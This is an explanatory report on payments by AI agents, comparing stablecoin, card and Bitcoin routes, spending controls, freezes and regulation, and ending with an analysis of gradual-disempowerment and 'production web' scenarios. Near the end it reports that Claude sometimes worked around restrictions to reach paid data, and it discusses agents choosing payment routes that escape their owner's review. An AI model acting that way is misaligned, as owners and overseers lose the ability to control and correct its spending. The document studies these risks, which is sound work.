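Chainalysis, like TRM, sells blockchain tracing. In June it reported more than 100 million x402 transactions on Base (Crowdfund Insider, *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*). Its October report raised the figure to 138.5 million by the end of September (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). The academic counts imply a higher total. Adding the 11.6 million payments that Jin and colleagues found in July to the 136.7 million already on Base by late June gives more than 148 million by early August, so Chainalysis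 must have used a narrower rule for counting transactions.

The October report's figures on wallet activity are more informative than its total. In late 2025, the median new wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before paying for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. We'd expect this pattern if developers were using the wallets for continuing work, but an operator that funds hundreds of its own wallets and sets them running would also produce it.

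FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that Chainalysis also found the use of AI models to be the largest category of purchases, with US wallets making 88.1% of the payments in that category. An agent could plausibly use x402 to pay a more capable model for help, but so could a programmer's script that sends the same model a list of questions.

The number of "agents" is even less reliable than the number of payments. TFTC, a Bitcoin-focused outlet, reports that Coinbase counted about 165 million transactions and 69,000 active agents this spring. crypto.news attributes roughly the same number of transactions to Base but reports more than 480,000 agents. The larger figure is close to the 491,587 paying addresses in the academic data for Base, so it probably counts addresses. KPMG gives 417,010 for February and calls them buyers. If each address is counted separately,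 the operator with 337 wallets would count as 337 agents or buyers.

| Publisher | Coverage | Payments | Value | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs (Hodge) | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Sells tracing and monitoring |
| Keyrock (Harvey) | Year to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | Trades cryptocurrency; worked with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals |
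| Coinbase (reported by TFTC) | Running total, spring 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | Created x402 and Base |
| Chainalysis (reported by Ishtiaque) | Base, to September 2026 | 138.5 million | Not given | Sells tracing and monitoring |
| *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Academic; no product to sell |
| Visa and Artemis | x402 to April 21, 2026, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Visa runs a card network and contributed to MPP |
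| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to August 3, 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | Academic; no product to sell |

### Purchases that leave no public record

All of these figures exclude payments made by card or from a bank account. Dune's dataset of agent payments covers x402 and MPP's stablecoin methods, but not MPP card payments. Lookups paid from a prepaid account are missing too, so whether outsiders can count the investor's purchase depends on how the investor pays.

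No card network or large bank appears to have published both the number and the value of purchases by agents in 2026. Visa says that cards work well for larger purchases, such as flights, but doesn't say how many of these there were. Visa has an interest in this claim, because its existing business would keep the larger purchases.

The closest thing to a comparison is a figure from Alipay, the Chinese payment app run by Ant Group. Alipay had completed 300 million payments by AI agents by September 2026, according to Caijing's *支付宝 AI 支付获全球支付创新大奖* (2026). That is 50% more than TRM counted on three blockchains before screening. But the figure comes without a total value or a definition of an agent payment, and it might include orders that a person placed in a chat and then confirmed. Outsiders can't screen Alipay's private records the way TRM screened the blockchains. Ant also has an interest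 in reporting a large number, since its chief executive has been predicting "explosive growth" in agent purchases, according to Yicai Global's *Ant CEO Predicts ‘Explosive Growth’ in Agentic Commerce* (2026).

So we can't calculate stablecoins' market share. Still, the Alipay figure is a good reason not to assume that stablecoins dominate agent payments just because they dominate the ones outsiders can see.

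Cards wouldn't need many customers to exceed stablecoins in the value of agent payments. If 200 people each had an agent buy one pair of the investor's $80 shoes by card every month, they would spend $16,000, more than all the agents in TRM's estimate of $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Stablecoins could still be far ahead in the number of payments, because a data lookup costs only two cents.

Financial markets reacted to forecasts of agent payments well before there was much agent spending to measure. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reports that a research firm's hypothetical scenario, in which agents avoided card fees, caused shares in Visa, Mastercard and American Express to fall by as much as 5% in one session. The shares later recovered.

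### Mostly one company's dollars

On the three blockchains TRM examined, USDC made up $52.47 million of the $52.68 million that x402 carried, or 99.6%. Keyrock's figure is 98.6%. These shares are more reliable than the estimates of agent activity, because the ledger does record which token moved. TRM didn't limit its search to USDC, whereas the academic studies counted only USDC.

Hodge notes that nearly every seller in the catalog asks for USDC, so an agent with any other token usually couldn't have bought anything. USDC is also the default in x402's standard setup. The 99.6% agrees with the Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey, in which models most often chose stablecoins for payments, but sellers and developers could have produced it even if agents never compared USDC with other kinds of money.

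Bitcoin is absent partly because researchers counted payments through x402, which in practice is a stablecoin protocol. An agent that pays over Lightning leaves no public record of each purchase, so nobody can make an equivalent count. Payment records also can't be used to test the survey's other main result, that models would save in bitcoin, because saving involves no purchases. Still, no published data of this size supports the prediction that agents will adopt Bitcoin for payments.

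The recorded payments show that software can use a stablecoin system at scale, but not that agents are moving to money that no company controls. x402 payments on Base rely on Circle's token and depend heavily on one facilitator, which submitted 63.5% of them. Harvey calls the reliance on a single stablecoin issuer a vulnerability, because a problem with Circle's reserves, legal status or technology could affect almost every agent that pays this way.

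## Where people can see, stop or reverse an agent's payment

Suppose the investor raises the agent's budget from $5 to $500 and asks it to buy last month's Bitcoin trading data, which a data company sells for $2. The agent misreads the product list and buys the company's ten-year archive for $200. The company delivers what the agent ordered. The investor sees the payment the next morning and wants the money back.

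The agent could have paid with a card token, with a card under an AP2 mandate, in USDC through x402, or in bitcoin from a wallet whose key it holds. People can intervene before the payment on all four routes. Afterward, they keep some power over a card payment but little over one in USDC or bitcoin.

### Before the agent pays

The investor first decides how much money the agent can reach. A wallet that still held five dollars couldn't have paid for the archive. Credit cards often have limits of several thousand dollars, so at this stage a small wallet can be a better safeguard than a card. The exchange that sells the investor USDC or bitcoin can also intervene, but only until the money reaches the agent's own wallet. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper for businesses that hold stablecoins, reports that Coinbase's user agreement lets the company suspend accounts, stop them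 from sending digital assets, and terminate transactions.

A spending limit would stop the purchase on any of the four routes, if somebody had set one. With AP2, the credential provider should refuse to issue a payment token when the order breaks the conditions the investor signed. A mandate for "last month's data, up to $10" would block the purchase of the archive, but a mandate for "market data, up to $500" would allow it.

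According to Circle's *Custom policies*, an agent wallet can move only 100 USDC a month unless its owner sets other limits. The owner can cap spending per transaction, day, week or month and list the addresses the wallet may pay. Every change requires a code that Circle sends by email, so the owner should keep the agent out of that mailbox. Circle can enforce these rules only on requests that pass through its own systems.

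Under its *Outflow policy*, the wallet company MetaMask asks the owner to approve any payment that would take a rolling 24-hour total over the limit. MetaMask warns that the total doesn't yet include some kinds of signed permission. An x402 payment starts with a signed permission, so the investor should test whether x402 payments count toward the total before relying on this limit.

Developers who build their own agents have to do more of this work. Coinbase's software kit for x402 includes spending controls, but developers have to turn them on. The kit keeps its running total of spending in memory by default, so developers who want the limit to survive a restart have to connect a database. Coinbase also offers ready-made agent wallets with caps per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

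In all these examples, a company or the agent's own software enforces the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter design in which the wallet is a program on the blockchain. A payment goes through only if it satisfies the wallet's rules, such as a cap on total spending. If the investor alone holds the key that changes those rules, a confused agent can't loosen them. Bitcoin has no such built-in cap, but a Bitcoin wallet can require two signatures, one from the agent and one from the investor. The $200 payment would then wait until the investor woke up and signed it.

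Software wallets can hold payments for approval too. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, a payment waits for the owner to approve it by phone or email if MetaMask's security scan flags it or its policies don't allow it automatically. The outflow limit applies in "Guard Mode", which MetaMask recommends over the alternative, "Beast Mode". MetaMask offers both modes only for wallets whose keys it keeps on its servers. Users who supply their own keys get more independence but fewer of these checks.

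So people can review some payments on a permissionless network. The investor could require approval for anything above $10, which would hold the archive purchase for review and let thousands of two-cent lookups through. But the investor has to set that rule in advance, and a developer in a hurry may not offer the option.

### Screening and settlement

Banks check card payments for fraud within a second or two. Many x402 payments go through a similar check by Coinbase's facilitator, which declines any that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Circle also monitors the wallets it provides to developers and acts on any that send money to or receive it from a sanctioned address. Companies do this partly because US sanctions law requires it and partly under their own rules.

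Coinbase's checks don't cover every payment. Its *FAQ* notes that anyone can run a facilitator. The company expects some businesses to run private ones with their own identity checks, but another operator could check less than Coinbase does. A direct Bitcoin payment doesn't use a facilitator, and if one miner refuses to process it, another can include it.

This screening looks for bad parties, so none of it would catch the archive purchase, where the order is wrong but neither the investor nor the data company is a criminal.

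The time people have to cancel a payment differs a lot between the routes. A shop that takes cards through Stripe normally collects the money immediately after an agent's purchase. Stripe's *Handle orders from agents* says the shop can choose to collect later. The investor could then call in the morning, and the company could cancel the charge before taking any money. Coinbase says x402 payments settle in about one second and describes ordinary ones as "irreversible once executed". Circle's *USDC Terms* also warn that "USDC transactions are not reversible."

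A Bitcoin payment takes about ten minutes, on average, to get into a block. Until then, many wallets let the payer try to replace it with a transaction that pays a higher fee and returns the money. This doesn't always work, and an investor who is asleep would miss the chance. Still, the older, slower Bitcoin network gives a person more time to react than the one designed for software.

### When the seller wants dollars

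The data company now holds 200 USDC. If it wants to pay its staff in dollars, it can redeem the tokens with Circle or sell them on an exchange. Circle redeems tokens only for customers who have opened an account and passed its identity checks. An exchange normally checks identities too, and can suspend an account while it investigates. Bitcoin sellers use the same kind of exchange.

This step gives investigators their best chance to connect an address with a name. But it can come hours or years after the payment, and a seller who spends the tokens directly may never reach it. If sellers' agents also become buyers, their money will pass less often through a company that knows who they are.

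### Getting the $200 back

The investor should first ask the data company for a refund. If the company agrees, the payment system hardly matters. Stripe tells sellers that their existing card refund process works for agents' orders too, and a seller paid through x402 can send the USDC back in a new transfer.

If the company refuses, the investor may not get the money back by disputing the card charge. US credit card rules let a cardholder dispute a charge within 60 days of receiving the statement if the seller didn't deliver what it agreed to. The bank then has up to two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. The rules also cap a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50. But the data company delivered what the agent ordered, and the investor had authorized the agent to use the card, so the bank could reasonably side with the company.

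A mandate would improve the evidence, but it might not help the investor. If the investor signed for "last month's data, up to $10", the record shows that the agent or the credential provider broke the conditions. But if the investor signed for "market data, up to $500", the data company can use the record to show that it did nothing wrong.

Cards protect the investor much better if the seller is dishonest. If the company had taken the $200 and sent nothing, the investor would probably have won the dispute. With x402, the investor would have to find the seller, sue, or persuade a court to have the tokens frozen, none of which makes sense for $200. Some companies are starting to sell a substitute. MetaMask, for example, covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it judged safe. This seems to be aimed at scams and security failures, so it may not help an investor whose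 agent bought the wrong product.

The table summarizes these points. On any route, a court can also order the seller to repay the investor if the investor can identify the seller.

| Stage | Card token | Card with an AP2 mandate | USDC through x402 | Bitcoin with the agent's own key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The bank sets the credit limit | As with a card token | The investor chooses the balance; an exchange can refuse to supply it | As with USDC |
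| Spending limit | The token's issuer, in seconds, if the token has a limit | The credential provider, in seconds, under the signed conditions | The wallet provider or wallet program, before payment, under the owner's rules | The wallet software, if the owner sets a limit |
| Approval | The investor, if the bank asks | The investor, when signing the conditions | The investor, if the wallet holds payments for approval | The investor, if the wallet needs a second signature |
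| Screening | The bank, in seconds, under the law and its own fraud rules | As with a card token | The facilitator, in about a second, under sanctions law and its own rules | Nobody has to approve it |
| Settlement | The seller can cancel before it collects | As with a card token | Nobody, after about a second | The payer may be able to replace it for about ten minutes |
| Conversion to bank money | Not needed | Not needed | Circle or an exchange, under identity and sanctions rules | An exchange, under the same rules |
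| Recovery | The bank, within about three months, under card law | As with a card token, with the mandate as evidence | The issuer can freeze the tokens, usually after a court order | No issuer can help |

### What a freeze can do

Circle and Tether, the two largest stablecoin issuers, can freeze their tokens in a wallet no matter who holds its key. Both have blocklists in their tokens' code, as *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* explains, but they use them differently.

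Circle's terms let it block any address that it decides, "in its sole discretion", may be connected to illegal activity. But its access denial policy normally requires a legal order, so Circle acts less readily than someone who read only the terms would expect. Tether grants some police requests without a court order, and told ICIJ that it had helped freeze about $4.7 billion. Circle says its stricter approach protects against arbitrary or political interference. Tether's approach is better for a victim whose money is about to move, but it gives less protection to a business that the police have wrongly suspected.

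A case in Wisconsin shows how slow recovery can be, even after a successful freeze. A scammer who first texted the victim around May 2025 later persuaded him to put savings into a fake investment platform. In August, a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and Circle did so at once. In December, a judge ordered the company to cancel the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle replied that it was technically unable to do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor. The company called the complaint meritless and disputed the court's jurisdiction.

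An issuer that can freeze a token may not be able to return it to a victim. Tether can destroy tokens in a suspect's wallet and issue replacements, and says it has reissued $1.1 billion this way. One tracing expert told ICIJ that Circle could do the same simply by updating its code. New York prosecutors suspect that Circle has a financial motive for not doing so, because it keeps earning interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. Circle says it has since reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on a way to compensate victims.

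A freeze can also affect the wrong people, because Circle can block only whole addresses, not individual tokens. If the data company received one stolen payment and a court ordered its address blocked, the company would lose access to all the USDC it kept there, including the investor's $200. In March 2026, Circle froze 16 addresses in one evening and unfroze one within days. Francis reports in *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* that critics had called the freeze overbroad and a danger to unrelated businesses.

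### Payments that are too small and too many

The agent could also waste $200 a little at a time. If a programming error made it repeat a two-cent lookup 10,000 times, at ten requests per second, the money would be gone in 17 minutes.

Hodge argues that payments like these escape controls in two ways. First, they are too small to reach nearly every threshold for value. US banks, for example, have to pass on the payer's details with transfers of $3,000 or more, while the x402 payments that TRM counted averaged 26 cents. Second, there are so many of them that they exceed nearly every threshold for the number of payments. A person who made 500 payments in a day would look suspicious, but the investor's agent may do this on an ordinary job. Unless somebody reset it for software, an alarm that counts payments would go off so often that people would soon ignore it.

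Banks can give a person a chance to stop a payment by putting a confirmation step, a temporary hold or a review queue between the customer's instruction and the payment. In x402, the agent signs the payment and the facilitator submits it, and Hodge finds no point between those steps where a person could review it. Even if there were one, nobody could review ten payments a second, or would want to review payments of two cents each.

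This argument is strong against limits on single payments but much weaker against limits on total spending. Circle's default cap would stop the runaway agent after 5,000 lookups, so the investor would lose $100 instead of $200. A daily cap of $10 would stop it after 500. The review that Hodge says is missing can also happen earlier, in the wallet, before the agent signs anything. An investor with one agent and one wallet can therefore solve the problem fairly simply.

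Banks, issuers and regulators have a harder job because they have to notice patterns across many wallets whose owners they can't identify. Hodge recommends monitoring designed for the number of payments instead of their value. This recommendation follows from the figures, whatever TRM's interest in it, and would apply equally to a card network that started processing payments of a fraction of a cent.

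### Who is responsible for the payment

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what people need to know after an agent has paid: who authorized the payment, what mandate limited it, which seller the agent chose, whether the seller delivered, and how to reconstruct what happened. In the archive purchase, a card statement names the investor's account and the seller. A mandate adds the conditions that the investor signed. The public record of an x402 payment names neither the investor nor the seller. None of the three shows why the agent chose the archive, which is what the investor most wants to know. The agent's logs might show the reason if the developer kept them.

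Gong treats the legal principal as a person or an institution, however much an agent does on its own. On this view the investor is responsible for the $200, but somebody still has to find the investor. Owners can declare in a public registry that an agent is theirs, but Hodge notes that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims. Circle accepts no duty to trace where a holder's USDC came from. The proposed US identity checks that Sanneh reported on wouldn't help much, because they cover only issuers' direct customers.

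Investigators can often get around this by starting with the exchange that sold the USDC, because it checked its customer's identity. But getting the legal authority they need to see its records takes time, and the method only works if a regulated company was involved somewhere in the chain of payments. A bank already has its customer's name on file when the payment happens.

The investor's agent may rely on one company's model, another's wallet and a third's data, and may delegate work to other agents. Gong argues that checking whether an account holder authorized a payment is no longer enough, because each important step must also stay within the principal's mandate. If the archive purchase came from a subagent that was never given the $10 limit, the payment could have a valid signature at every step even though nobody wanted it.

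Companies are trying to attach identities to agents' payments. Circle and Proof, an identity verification company, announced in October that they would demonstrate how open identity and payment protocols can work together, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026). Such a system could link x402 payments to their owners, much as card tokens are linked to theirs. If sellers began to require it, the payments would also become less permissionless.

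### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read a public ledger, which is a large advantage over bank records. TRM and the academic researchers could screen x402 payments without permission, whereas only Ant Group can check Alipay's.

The investor can also use the ledger to check the agent's expense report, which may be mistaken, and the seller's records, which may be poor, as the Agent Money Benchmark did. With a prepaid account, the investor must rely on the data company's count of the agent's lookups.

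Outsiders can also check how issuers use their powers. Circle promises to publish its blocked addresses and the amounts frozen in them, and a blockchain researcher told ICIJ that at least 119 million USDC was frozen in total. When Circle froze the 16 addresses in March, independent investigators noticed and objected. If a bank closed 16 accounts by mistake, the public might never hear about it.

More people can see the ledger than can see a bank's records, but it doesn't include the customer's name, which a bank has, or the seller's line of business, which a bank usually has. The ledger can still expose honest users. A competitor who learned the investor's address could see which data companies the agent paid and how often, and might guess what the investor was about to trade. Payments over Lightning avoid this exposure but lack the benefits of a public record.

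### The law in December 2026

Congress passed the *GENIUS Act*, the main US stablecoin law, in July 2025, and it will take effect on January 18, 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, completed a rule implementing the act in October, and the rule takes effect the same day. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) lists the rule's main subjects as reserves, redemption, custody and risk management. These have more to do with whether a token is worth a dollar than with who can stop an agent from spending it.

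The rules on screening are at an earlier stage. The central proposal, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) dates to April 8, is FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). It would treat stablecoin issuers as financial institutions, as the Act requires. Issuers would then need internal controls, risk assessments and a sanctions program, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). OCC's *Bulletin 2026-28* (2026) describes a companion proposal for supervising and enforcing these duties at the issuers the OCC oversees. In October, the OCC still listed money laundering and sanctions as matters for a separate rule.

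Another proposal could matter more to the sellers that agents pay. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*, reported in August that the Treasury wanted to extend liability under the Act to exchanges, which would put more pressure on the companies that turn tokens into dollars.

The Act also requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders, including orders to freeze or burn tokens. After January 18, Circle may find it harder to argue that it can't cancel stolen tokens. But the Act's definition of a lawful order covers orders issued under federal law, so a state warrant like the one in Wisconsin may not qualify.

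The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) lets anyone who holds a stablecoin tied to a single currency redeem it with the issuer at face value, but Circle's terms for the rest of the world give no such right to holders without a Circle account. Separate EU rules require exchanges to collect details of the payer and the recipient for crypto transfers of any size, and to check who controls a self-custody wallet when a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from it. These rules apply to companies that handle transfers for customers, so payments sent directly from one self-custody wallet to another are not covered.

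EU payment law might even help with the archive. If a payer approves a card payment without knowing the exact amount, and the seller charges more than the payer could reasonably have expected, the payer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund. Lawmakers wrote this rule with hotels and car rental companies in mind, but an investor who let an agent spend "up to $500" and expected a $2 charge could try to use it. The bank might answer that the agent knew the price and that the agent's knowledge counts as the investor's.

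The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, also places duties on exchanges and other intermediaries, not on people who hold their own keys. It asks countries to monitor the risks of direct transfers between users and lets them restrict exchanges' dealings with self-custody wallets. It is less clear how these standards apply to an x402 facilitator, which submits payments but never holds the money.

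Regulators, including Singapore's central bank, have said more about checking agents than about who pays for their mistakes. Under existing US law, the customer may have to pay. Someone who gives another person their debit card is generally responsible for what that person spends until they tell the bank to stop allowing it, and a bank could argue that the same rule applies to an AI agent. The customer might then have a better claim against the company that supplied the agent than against the bank or the seller. The success of that claim will depend mostly on the company's terms of service, which will be the same whether the agent paid by card, in USDC or in bitcoin.

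## Whether many small choices could move the economy beyond human control

The investor can limit one agent to five dollars, and hardly anyone else has reason to care how the agent spends them. But millions of people and companies may soon make similar decisions about their own agents, mostly with price and convenience in mind. Several writers on AI fear that decisions like these could add up to an economy that people no longer direct, even if nobody intended it. Applied to payments, the argument has five steps:

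1. Payment rails that suit machines are cheaper for many transactions.
2. Agents, or the people who deploy them, choose rails by cost.
3. Those rails give people fewer chances to intervene.
4. Other controls don't make up for the loss.
5. So human control over economic activity declines.

The argument works only if "suit machines" means the same thing in steps 1 and 3. But some machine-readable payment rails, such as Visa's and Mastercard's services for agents, aren't hard to supervise. So the argument needs some reason to expect that the cheap rails will also be hard to supervise.

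### What competition puts pressure on

Agents have some reason to use payment systems built for machines, because supervision costs money. When an agent buys one two-cent item from each of 500 sellers, nobody can earn back the cost of vetting them all, and separate stablecoin payments are far cheaper than the alternatives. But those 500 purchases total only $10. Companies spend most of their money on things like wages, rent, equipment and large orders from suppliers they know, where a fixed fee of a few cents makes little difference. A huge number of payments could therefore move to a new system while making up very little of the economy.

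The best case for the second step rests on competition between companies and has little to do with fees. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and managing supplies. A company that kept strict human oversight would then probably lose business to companies that didn't, so most managers' preferences would matter little.

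Many small decisions to reduce oversight could plausibly move the economy beyond human control, but differences in payment fees are too small to have that effect. For 500 lookups from one seller, topping up an account by card costs nine cents more than paying for each lookup in USDC. If a person instead spends ten seconds approving each lookup, at $30 an hour, the approvals cost about $42. So competition mostly pushes companies to remove the person, which they can do with any payment system. A company that pays by card but has dropped its approvals and spending limits has less control over its agents than a rival that gives them a stablecoin wallet capped at $10 a day.

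### Agents that avoid oversight and people who give it up

People could lose control because agents try to escape it, or because people themselves stop using it to gain speed or save money.

An agent that wanted to escape oversight might choose bitcoin over a card because no bank could stop the payment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, including to reach data that required a token or a fee. This tells us very little about how a model would choose to pay, since getting around a fee means avoiding payment. Models have also praised money that no bank can freeze, but they did so after a prompt described them as autonomous agents.

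Researchers could learn more from a fairly simple experiment in which they give an agent two wallets with the same fees and balances, tell it that its owner reviews only one, and record which one it uses. It would be a bad sign if the agent preferred the unreviewed wallet only for purchases its owner would dislike, but an agent that preferred it for everything might just be avoiding delays.

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about people giving up control, which could happen without any AI system seeking power. Suppose the investor reads the agent's spending log every month for a year and finds no mistakes. The investor stops reading the log, then raises the budget from $500 to $5,000 so that the agent won't have to ask for more. Both decisions are sensible given the agent's record. But if the agent later starts buying the wrong data, the investor will take much longer to notice and will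 lose more.

Companies have other reasons to make such decisions. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and AI systems have few equivalent costs, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. They also expect companies to stop investing in human skills that AI may soon replace. A company that expected agents to take over its purchasing might stop training buyers, and after a few years nobody there could tell whether the agents were buying well. Requiring a person to approve large orders would then do little to catch bad ones.

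A perfectly obedient agent wouldn't prevent any of this, because it would be doing what its principal asked. Making models better behaved therefore helps keep agents from evading oversight, but it does little to keep people from giving that oversight up.

### If the banks automate too

The third step is partly true of individual payments, because card payments are easier to reverse than payments in USDC or bitcoin. It is less clear that this difference matters for the economy as a whole.

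*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a future "production web", a group of companies that run almost entirely on software and trade mostly with each other. The companies negotiate so quickly that banks run by people slow them down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that ordinary payments left, and they learn little from audits. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, everyone depends on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up resources that people, but not machines, need to survive, such as drinking water.

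The missing paper trail looks less likely now than it did in 2021. Agents that pay in digital currency mostly use USDC, so regulators would still have a public record of the payments, though they might not know who made them or why.

Another version of Critch's story, in which some banks automate to keep up and the companies go on using them, is more damaging to the third step. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how the spending benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance, and the story ends the same way.

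Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition to produce more keeps the process going, whether new currencies replace the banks or the banks automate.

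If Critch is right, moving agents to payment systems built for machines isn't what causes people to lose control, and keeping agents on cards and bank accounts wouldn't prevent it. A bank gives people little more control than a blockchain does if its software approves thousands of payments a second under rules that no employee fully understands.

The story is least convincing about the companies' goals. Critch says that they loosely aim to maximize production, but that their true objectives are opaque and result from how developers trained the software. If a company's software did what its owners wanted, they could tell it to stop using up the drinking water. For the story to end as it does, either the software must have goals that its owners didn't choose, or the owners must fail to agree with their rivals to slow down together. Both are serious possibilities, but neither depends on how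 the companies pay each other.

Money plays a larger part in the fastest version of the story. A fictional company called CoinMart invents a currency and gives away software that negotiates deals in it, because more transactions would raise the currency's value. Within five months, organizations run by this software are doing business with almost every major company. Circle, which earns interest on the reserves behind USDC, has a similar but milder incentive.

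### Whether the law can make up the loss

Besides stopping payments, people can control an economy by switching agents off, suing their owners, taxing companies and banning products. The fourth step is true only if these controls are also too weak.

Hadfield and Koh think the most obvious legal control, holding a registered person or company responsible for everything an agent does, would be harder than it sounds. Few legal systems hold people liable for events they couldn't foresee or avoid. A principal is also normally liable only for acts within the authority it gave the agent or appeared to give it. An investor who told an agent to buy last month's Bitcoin data would struggle to deny responsibility for that purchase. But someone who told an agent to "go make $1 million" could plausibly say they never foresaw or authorized how it did so. Hadfield and Koh expect that AI agents will need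 new liability rules, so the law can't yet fully make up for weaker control over payments.

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson was more optimistic about law, arguing that people should care more about sharing good laws with machines than about giving machines the right values. Someone choosing a country to retire in wants neighbors who respect property, and doesn't much mind what else they value. Hanson thought that if machines settled disputes among themselves under the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on what they owned even after their work had lost its value.

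If Hanson is right, institutions built only for machines could be dangerous, because the protection he describes depends on machines, or their owners, needing the same law that people need. If agents handled all their disputes through escrow code and their own registries, their owners would lose less when ordinary courts became slow or unfair, and would have less reason to defend those courts. Separate courts for machines could therefore be a bigger risk than separate money. Making ordinary courts faster and easier for software to use would avoid this problem, but would take far longer than writing an escrow program.

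A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that machines that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than machines that only traded with them. Hanson answers in *Chalmers Reply #2* that this ideal is too hard to reach, because it would require proof that AI systems, and every system they built, would always keep certain values. He thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, and says there are many successful historical analogies.

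Those analogies come from societies where governments needed their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have stayed responsive largely because they relied on people for taxes, work and military service. A government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some countries funded by oil. It could then change property law to suit the companies. This is the best reply to Hanson, because a law protects people only while someone with power has a reason to enforce it.

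Peter Salib, one of the scholars who proposed the A-corp, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people would make them less likely to attack humanity. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest restricting AI ownership of assets and AI participation in markets. An AI with property has more to lose from a conflict, but people don't control the wealth it owns. A government can't follow both proposals fully, so it would have to decide whether conflict with AIs or loss of control over the economy is the greater danger.

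### When delegation becomes a loss of control

Even if the first four steps were true, the fifth wouldn't necessarily follow. An investor whose agent buys 500 figures has delegated 500 small decisions but may have more influence over the result, because nobody would have bought that many by hand. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment more strictly, as being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

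Their economic argument is about income more than payments. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Companies therefore have to make things that people want and pay people to help make them. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and have less to spend, and companies would produce more for whoever had the money. In the milder outcome, people would still be well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, they might not be able to afford land, energy or other necessities.

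An agent that spends an investor's money on a report for that investor does little to move the economy beyond human control, because its purchases still serve a person. The danger would come from agents that kept their earnings, or from automated companies that bought mostly from each other. A permissionless payment system could make it easier for an agent to keep its earnings, since nobody would have to open an account for it. But somebody would also have to build agents that work for themselves and let them keep the money.

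Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines take over an economy because its price system fails to allocate resources properly. A machine can make goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and the market can't perfectly distinguish them from normal machines. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is heavily simplified. Its result depends on the market's inability to tell the machines apart, so it supports identifying agents more than any particular kind of money.

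*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption matters because a gradual loss of control would probably cause visible failures along the way. If purchasing agents began to empty company accounts, the companies would restrict them and regulators would probably step in. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that companies might use their growing wealth to weaken the regulators first. Other industries have tried this, as tobacco companies did in their long campaign to influence governments and public opinion, but such efforts don't always succeed.

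Better measurement would help show which side is right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking "the scale of unsupervised AI spending", among other indicators, but someone would first have to define "unsupervised". The investor might count as supervising a purchase by approving it, by setting a budget that allowed it, or merely by reading about it in the log. Public ledgers don't record any of these. Wallet companies and card networks know which limits and approvals applied to many payments, so they could publish totals for each. For now, the $5,000 to $11,000 a month that TRM Labs attributes to agents on three blockchains is far too little to affect who directs the economy, although agents may spend much more by card.

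### Making supervision cheap enough to keep

If people give up oversight because it is slow and expensive, one remedy is to make supervised payment systems as cheap and as easy for software to use as unsupervised ones. Card networks are already working on ease of use, but matching the price of unsupervised systems requires cheaper supervision.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that software do most of the supervision. Automated overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. A second automated system could place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while it collected the relevant data. Human experts would review only the most complex, unusual or high-stakes cases, using tamper-proof records of what the agents had done.

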